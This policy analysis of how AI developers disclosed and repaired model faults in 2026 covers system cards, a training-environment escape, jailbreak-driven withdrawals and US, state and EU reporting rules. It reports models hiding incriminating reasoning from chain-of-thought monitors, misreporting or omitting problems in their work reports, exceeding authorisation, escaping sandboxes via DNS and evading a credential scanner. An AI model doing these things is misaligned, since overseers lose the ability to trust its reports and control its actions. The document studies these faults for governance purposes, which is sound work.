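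Anthropic's "over 99%" measures a classifier trained against one known technique, while OpenAI's 91.5% measures the model's refusals across a collection of techniques. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that Fable 5 was ten times safer. A company could improve either figure by choosing easier attacks, so readers can learn little from a block rate without a list of the attack types tested.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what the agents had done in July. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the break-in occurred and placed tempting targets, called honeypots, in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around a safety check that had just refused one of its actions.

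OpenAI qualified these results within days. According to the 9 September entry in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it clarified which tests it built after training and how the honeypot test relates to training. These details matter because a model that has practised on similar scenarios should do well on them, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would do in unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also wrote in the log that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This caveat is correct, but it would have been more useful in the 1 September post, where people first read that Astra made no such attempts.

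There is also some doubt about whether Astra behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is checking. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. According to the news site Transformer, Astra can deliberately manipulate that text to hide incriminating information, and seems more likely to do so when it suspects that it is being watched. OpenAI acknowledged that this ability makes the chain of thought less reliable evidence of alignment. Transformer also reports that an independent evaluation by the UK's AISI found that Astra could solve, without writing out any reasoning, maths problems that take an expert about half an hour. In such cases there is no written reasoning to monitor, although the model's actions are still visible.

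The company had better data for estimating frequency than it put in its September post. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's summary of the system card, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra set off roughly half as many high-severity alarms as GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of that size could also support an estimate of the absolute rate. By the rule of three, a behaviour that never occurred in 54,000 independent tasks would probably occur in fewer than one in 18,000 similar ones. Customers can learn from "half as many" only that Astra did better than Sol, whose rate they may not know.

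OpenAI gave more practical detail about what users would notice. It warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended, including in long tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. Anthropic's notice for Fable 5 left out the equivalent difference between its apps and its API. OpenAI limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with the model, also mentioned encrypting saved copies of the weights, which would make a stolen copy harder to use.

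### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to the user.

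This disclosure was unusual because OpenAI could have delayed the launch without giving a reason. But "didn't quite meet the bar" leaves unclear how high the bar was and how far below it the model fell. Without a rate for 6.1, nobody outside the company could later check whether a successor had improved.

OpenAI launched the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the launch and repeats the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with better results on demanding tasks, lower costs and documents that "read less like AI". The information about faults is in the system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

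According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. That sounds a lot like the second of the two faults that stopped 6.1. An omission may be less serious than a false statement, and 6.2 may well be much better than 6.1 in this respect. But the passages that thezvi quotes compare 6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, not 6.1, so they don't show how much of the fault OpenAI removed between September and November.

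Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still investigating the causes of the omissions when it launched the model. Anyone who has the model do long tasks unattended needs to know this, because the model's report may be the only thing they read. A figure such as omissions per hundred reports would help them decide how much of the work to check.

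The card also reports that both models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. The new Astra was also considerably better at attacks, so a jailbreak would have been more valuable. On recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by making the models refuse more by default, and accepted that this would hinder some legitimate research. It says the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work. It also restricted the most permissive cyber settings to a smaller group, which it approves separately under the name Daybreak Red.

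OpenAI's description of the trade-off is quite good, and more specific than Anthropic's general warning about false positives in Fable 5. thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting the weaker resistance plainly, and thinks it has been only partly fixed. He is much more worried by OpenAI's admissions that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. If a model can tell when it is being tested, a good result on the faults that stopped 6.1 is weaker evidence that customers won't encounter them.

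Outside testers examined the model's abilities more than its honesty. AISI placed it at the frontier for cyber capability. The security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's reading of its results, though the model did discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. No model solved any of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges. Such tests help show what an attacker would gain from the model, but not whether it tells users the truth about the work it has done.

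### The training pause of September

A separate incident led OpenAI to pause the training of its most capable models for 11 days. On 20 September, a research model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool didn't help, and the environment had no direct internet access. The model found that the DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses, was passing queries outside the environment, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

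Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) gives a timeline from the report that OpenAI published five days later. The monitoring system detected the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person began to review it soon afterwards. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone cancelled it manually about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then blocked the route in two independent ways and decided not to resume training that model.

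These times are among the most useful figures in any of OpenAI's disclosures because they separate the time taken to detect a problem from the time taken to stop it. If OpenAI had published only the 15-minute figure, readers would have assumed a fast response. The company has since built a central shutdown system called Control Room. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of an OpenAI document of 18 November, reports that the system can halt output from research models within 35 seconds of receiving a stop instruction, and that it doesn't depend on each project having its own shutdown mechanism. This fixes the part that failed in September. The 35 seconds don't include the time a person or automated system takes to decide to give the instruction.

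OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. During the pause, it had directed teams of its AI agents to attack isolated copies of its systems. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. In a passage quoted by Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI wrote that they had found weaknesses in "almost every one" of the services that still connected the training environment to the outside. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access. It intends to continue doing so until its safeguards justify more access, but does not specify which improvements would be enough.

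The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's one-sentence summary of the remaining risk. OpenAI said it had found no way out that its agents could "trivially exploit" while also hiding from its monitors. The statement is honest, but a reader could easily miss that it does not rule out escape routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

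One of the flaws the agents found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web systems use. Its maintainers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it affected security, but hadn't issued a new version. After OpenAI reported the problem, the maintainers released updates and a public record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Brotli flaw was thus handled through the usual process for software vulnerabilities, but the public has only OpenAI's description of the several faults in its own systems that were part of the same disclosure.

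METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that an outside pilot review of some of those systems earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so the review is better evidence about the old safeguards than the current ones.

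In November, OpenAI announced a more permanent arrangement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names the assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and says the arrangement includes access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and some researchers think the company has delivered less. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the internal Slack.

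Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it speaks substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Even this limited access gives outsiders material that no tester of a finished product gets. But the restriction on conversations still hinders disclosure, because an employee who saw a fault early is the person most likely to know when the company discovered it.

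### Incidents with no return to explain

OpenAI has also published standalone incident reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered one such disclosure on 16 September, along with a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the incidents included hidden errors, misused credentials, files moved online and communication between environments that should have been separate. All six involved unreleased models. Customers had nothing to update or avoid, so the reports mainly served other developers, officials and anyone whose systems the models had touched.

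For that last group, a private message matters more than a public post. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, counts 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These figures count different things, and one incident may affect several organisations, but both are far larger than six. Readers can't tell how often a fault occurs from the incidents a company publishes unless they know how the company chose them.

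Other developers reported similar intrusions in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations dating back to April. At the end of August, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Google and Meta disclosed intrusions by their models during tests in August and September.

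The length of Anthropic's delay depends on when it is measured from. About three months or more passed between the earliest evaluations concerned and the public report, but Anthropic may have disclosed the intrusion soon after discovering it. Publishing both the evaluation and discovery dates would let readers distinguish slow detection from slow disclosure. The distinction matters because better monitoring helps with slow detection, but only a rule or outside pressure is likely to help with slow disclosure.

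A company that has paused testing or training has a fairly strong reason to publish its new precautions before it resumes. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test and have no way to opt out of the next one. Users of Fable 5, by contrast, could stop using it after its return if they found Anthropic's explanation unconvincing.

### Models that nobody can recall

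None of this applies to models whose weights anyone can download, such as gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI warned in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not add protections or revoke access if attackers retrained the models, and that businesses might have to build their own versions of the safeguards it supplies with its hosted models.

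OpenAI couldn't repair the models after release, so it tried to find the worst case beforehand. Its staff retrained the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Even with the company's own training methods, the retrained model didn't reach High, the level below Critical. OpenAI also compared it with open models that people could already download, and found that on most tests at least one of them nearly matched it. Anthropic later made the same argument about capability gain for Fable 5, but OpenAI made it before release, when it could still have decided not to publish the models.

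The test is sensible, but its result holds only for the methods of 2025. The weights stay in circulation while retraining techniques improve, and people can attach an old model to new tools. A developer that later discovers a serious flaw can still publish an advisory, and companies that host copies could then add a filter or switch to a newer model. People who want the dangerous behaviour will ignore the advice, and they may learn from the advisory which model to download. The case for publishing a detailed flaw after release is therefore weaker for open weights than for a hosted model, and the developer has to estimate the likelihood of exploitation before release.

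### Common practice and company habits

The companies agree most closely on restricting access. Futurum Group points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve the versions with the strongest cyber abilities for vetted users. OpenAI and Anthropic also warn customers that new safeguards will interrupt legitimate work, but neither gave a false-positive rate with that warning when it released Astra or redeployed Fable 5. Neither company published a probability that someone would exploit a flaw within a stated period. OpenAI's figures tend to compare models with each other, while Anthropic's best-known figure is a block rate for one technique.

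Other differences look more like habits. Anthropic published its notice for Fable 5 the day before it restored the model. OpenAI usually explains a return afterwards. It did so four days after it restarted its large training run in August, 22 days after the September pause ended, and several weeks after its long-running model came back into use. Customers didn't need advance notice of any of these, but outside experts lost the chance to comment on the precautions before OpenAI relied on them. But OpenAI revises its documents visibly. Its *Deployment safety* page lists dated additions to earlier system cards, and the change log for Astra's card shows that the company qualified its claims. OpenAI also describes what its safeguards missed, which Anthropic did only in a phrase for Fable 5.

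Companies seem to disclose faults faster when people outside the company can see them. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all made public statements within about four days when the problem was in a product people were using. The dates are often missing for faults inside a company. OpenAI took only five days to report the September incident, but the break-in at Hugging Face had already put OpenAI's internal tests under close scrutiny.

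In the table, "none" means that the company's account has no such item, and "not reported" means that press coverage doesn't mention one.

| Case | Finding | Cause given | Likelihood figure | Safeguards or repair | Outside check | Days from discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2025) | Flattered users | New training signal from user ratings | None | Earlier version restored | None | At most 4 from release |
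| xAI, Grok (July 2025) | Antisemitic posts | Outdated code that changed the bot's instructions | None; fault active for 16 hours | Code removed | None | About 4 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | A way round the cyber safeguards | Not explained | None; over 99% of one technique blocked | New classifier | CAISI, quoted by Anthropic | At most 3 from release to first statement |
| OpenAI, long-running model | Left its sandbox; evaded a scanner | Persistence; poor memory for instructions | None | Retraining; monitoring of whole sessions | None | Dates not given |
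| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber capability | A capability, not a fault | None; 91.5% of jailbreak tests refused | Refusal training, monitoring, restricted access | AISI | Not given; 25 from first warning to confirmation |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded its authorisation; misreported its work | Not reported | Not reported | Release cancelled | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Omits obstacles from reports; weaker against jailbreaks | Omissions still under investigation | Relative: omissions more likely than with GPT-6 Astra | More refusals, tighter access | AISI and Irregular, on cyber capability | Disclosed at launch |
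| OpenAI, research model (September 2026) | Reached the internet during training | DNS configuration error | Not reported; detected in under 15 minutes | Offline training, central shutdown | METR and Redwood reviewed related systems; fixes unverified | 5 |

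## What laws and governments require

Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's agreement to bring Fable 5 back, but it could decide almost entirely for itself what to tell the public. The main American and European rules apply when a developer launches a model, changes it substantially or discovers a serious incident. None of them has a separate category for returning a model to service, so a developer has to work out whether its case fits one of those three.

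| Rule | Could it cover a return? | What the developer provides | To whom and by when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Not addressed | Early access to the most capable models | Federal government, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's promises, June 2026 | Yes, if a significant jailbreak led to new safeguards | Notice of the jailbreak; the safeguards, for testing | Government officials, "quickly" | Promises, but the Commerce Department can reimpose its controls |
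| California SB 53, transparency report | Only for a "substantially modified" model | Summaries of risk assessments and outside evaluation | The public, by the time of deployment | Binding |
| California SB 53, incident report | Only if a critical safety incident has occurred | A short description and the reasons it qualifies | State emergency office, within 15 days; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Binding |
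| New York RAISE Act | Only if a reportable incident has occurred | A report of the incident | State government, within 72 hours | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, if the case for the model's safety no longer holds | An updated model report; reports of serious incidents | EU AI Office; first incident reports within 2 to 15 days | The Act is binding, the Code voluntary |

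### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5's launch. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber abilities.

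The order doesn't mention models that return after a withdrawal. A developer could offer the government a repaired model on the same terms, but a 30-day review would have lasted longer than Fable 5's 19-day suspension.

Under section 3(c) of the order, the framework doesn't authorise mandatory licences for releasing AI models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This didn't formally conflict with section 3(c), because the department relied on export-control law rather than the order. Section 3(c) therefore didn't protect developers from licensing under other laws.

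Section 2(d) creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse in which agencies and companies voluntarily coordinate to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. It is for flaws in ordinary software, including those an AI model finds. A jailbreak is a flaw in the model's own safeguards, so it doesn't fit the clearinghouse's stated purpose.

The government hasn't published the framework that followed. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. In August, officials showed companies the final version but didn't let them copy it, so the companies have to rely on memory. The framework contains no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Customers have no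 way to check whether a company followed the framework when it redeployed a model.

### The legal basis of the directive

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. It applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). As the law professor Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

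The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the regulation an odd choice, because the order restricted foreign nationals of every country and didn't identify the military uses it was meant to prevent.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner prompts the model and receives an answer. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The model's weights are the clearest example, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the model.

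The department could argue that the model's answers are themselves the technology the regulations cover, which includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes answers that help someone build tools for cyberattacks. But Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted the models as a whole, without naming any particular kind of answer.

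Treating access itself as an export is harder to defend. In a 2016 rule, the department said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. But Harvard Law Review notes that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. In January, the House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far.

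Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible and Harvard Law Review considers it novel and uncertain, but both accept that it covers control over the weights and doubt that it extends to ordinary use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

Anthropic also couldn't tell from the law what would end the restriction. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked the Commerce Department for its criteria and timeline for restoring access, and who would make the decision. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether other models still on sale had the same capability, and they requested answers by 26 June.

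On that date, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for some partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The Commerce Department had assessed "diversion risks", the risk that the technology would reach the wrong users, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This shows who decides, but gives the next developer little idea of what evidence to provide.

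### Anthropic's promises to the government

Anthropic made four commitments in its redeployment notice. It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the government's testers. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response for officials to test, and join the section 2(d) clearinghouse. It will also fund joint research and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

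The second commitment comes closest of these American arrangements to a rule for redeployment, because it covers both the flaw and the repair. But Anthropic promises to act "quickly" without setting a deadline, and it doesn't define "significant". It also doesn't promise to wait for the government's test results before it relies on a new safeguard. Anthropic could fill the first two gaps by choosing a level on the severity scale it is helping to draft and setting a deadline, such as notice within three days of any jailbreak rated Medium or above.

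For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

No statute requires these promises, but Anthropic would risk another shutdown by breaking them, because the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on the condition that the company cooperate. OpenAI and Google face no equivalent threat, and Anthropic has asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

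### California's SB 53 and a new classifier

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

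A developer that switches an unchanged model back on doesn't need a new report. Fable 5 is a harder case because it returned with a new classifier and, as far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, the same weights. Anthropic is the first to judge whether it needs a report, since the law leaves each large developer to describe in its own published framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require one.

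The definitions mostly suggest that a new classifier isn't enough. The only modifications the law lists when it counts the computing power used for a model are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which, unlike a new classifier, change the model's weights. But the law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that turns inputs into outputs, and a court could read "system" to include the classifiers that control which outputs reach the user.

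Whether a change could alter the conclusions of the risk assessment is a more sensible test of modification than whether the weights changed. If only the weights counted, Anthropic could remove Fable's classifiers and effectively give the public Mythos 5, which has the same weights, without having modified the model. A large loosening of the safeguards would probably meet the risk-assessment test, but the July classifier probably wouldn't, because it only made the model refuse more.

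Another part of SB 53 can apply to a redeployment notice even if the developer published it voluntarily. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company could break the law by announcing that its repair blocked 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon when it knew that a small rewording defeated the repair. Leaving out the number of trials, as Anthropic did, is much less likely to break the law, particularly when the finding has no clear link to catastrophic risk.

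### When a jailbreak counts as an incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

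California's list of reportable incidents doesn't include a jailbreak that researchers find and report before anyone misuses it. Only the last kind of incident on the list can occur without harm, and it requires the model to deceive its developer, whereas in a jailbreak the user gets around the safeguards. Anthropic therefore didn't have to report the Amazon finding to California. The exclusion was at least partly deliberate. A floor analysis from the California Legislature records that amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

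OpenAI's long-running model is a less clear case. It disguised a login credential to get past a scanner, although it told its user, and OpenAI would have to judge whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state laws don't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios. Under SB 53, a cyberattack by an unsupervised model counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

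SB 53 also uses a different baseline from the jailbreak severity scales. It excludes the risk from information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", a condition that a California State Assembly committee analysis repeats. On Anthropic's scale, comparison with weaker models can reduce a jailbreak's capability gain to zero, but SB 53 doesn't count those models. This means a company can't use another company's poor safeguards to excuse its own, but the law may sometimes count help that attackers already have as a risk from the model.

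Even when a developer has to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, the public may never learn which model was involved, because the report is exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Customers deciding whether to trust a redeployed model will learn almost nothing from either kind of disclosure.

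New York's RAISE Act has a much shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. Her office also said the act built on California's framework, but developers still have to check New York's definition separately, because three days is too little time to decide whether a finding counts.

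A bipartisan federal draft could weaken both laws. It would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to have systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers to test these models against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

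Under the EU AI Act, as in California, a harmless jailbreak isn't a serious incident. The Act's definition requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Its deadlines for a first report run from the moment a developer learns that its model was involved:

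- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The Code's rule on model reports is more relevant to a redeployment. A signatory gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the signatory must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. The AI Office should receive the new version within five business days.

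This test suits jailbreaks better than California's does, because a jailbreak can undermine the argument for a model's safety without changing the model. The argument for releasing Fable 5 depended heavily on its safeguards. A universal jailbreak for cyberattacks would probably trigger an update, while the Amazon technique might not if it was as minor as Anthropic says. The developer still makes the first judgement, but a regulator can question it. The public sees less, since signatories publish only summaries, and only when needed to deal with systemic risks.

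The Paris call for AI safety and security, a French-led declaration of November 2026, adds voluntary promises. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of their frontier models, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed. The most useful promise for comparing notices may be a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, which Global News describes in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told the broadcaster that he objected to nothing in the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it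 up.

### A standing process for jailbreaks

CNAS wants the NSA and CAISI to meet developers every month and track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The agencies would also run a permanent process for new jailbreaks. They would reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models across the industry, rate the risk, inform the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure. The government would then match its response to the rating.

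The rating has four parts. Universality is the range of requests the jailbreak unblocks. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task the model carries out with tools. "Unlocks" covers how dangerous the resulting help is and whether attackers could get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. Anthropic's draft scale has no direct equivalent of depth, which matters a great deal for cyberattacks because they often take many steps.

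This process would have helped in June, because an agency that ran the Amazon technique on Fable 5 and several other models could have published a finding on what the technique made possible. It might also have led the government to treat companies more consistently. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, but the Commerce Department issued no export-control directive against that model.

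The proposal covers withdrawing a model in much more detail than redeploying it. It sets no deadline for the agencies' assessment and no standard of evidence for a repair. It would also give the government a say over when researchers may publish. If the agencies never authorised disclosure, researchers could not use a publication date to press a slow developer to act.

### Fixed rules or discretion

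Trump administration officials have mostly avoided firm commitments. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the directive as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A reasonable argument for this flexibility is that officials may have classified evidence they can't publish, and that nobody could have written a detailed rule for a jailbreak that didn't yet exist. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* adds that if Fable's safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the model could pose the kind of national security risk for which governments intervene in other technologies.

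In June, Anthropic received no written standard, its customers couldn't predict when the model would return, and outsiders couldn't tell a security decision from a political one.

Some would rather leave more to the companies. In October, the White House and several developers released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary document that points towards self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Companies know their own systems best and can act within hours, but a company deciding whether to withdraw its own product has a financial reason to keep it online.

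Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set meaningful standards and a defined process. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned". Her position conflicts with CNAS's plan to give the NSA a central role. Some legislators want the government to have stronger powers and to give clearer reasons. Ted Lieu signed the letter to Lutnick and has also proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US cyber agency order developers to build in ways to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, CyberScoop reports.

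Anthropic has drafted its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report from October, says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could do so.

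Based on the published evidence, the Amazon finding would have fallen far short of that threshold, so Fable 5 would have stayed online. Anthropic benefits from such a high threshold. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's. The role for a judge is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because a court that can suspend a model can presumably also lift the suspension, and the developer could present evidence of a repair there.

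Officials have a much stronger case for discretion when withdrawing a model than when deciding whether to allow its return. If attackers are already using a jailbreak, officials may have to act within hours on incomplete evidence. By the time a developer has built and tested a repair, officials have had days or weeks to write down what they require. A law could let the government order a short emergency suspension but require officials, within perhaps a week, to give the developer written conditions for the model's return. It could also require the developer to publish the test results that met those conditions, except for details that would help an attacker.
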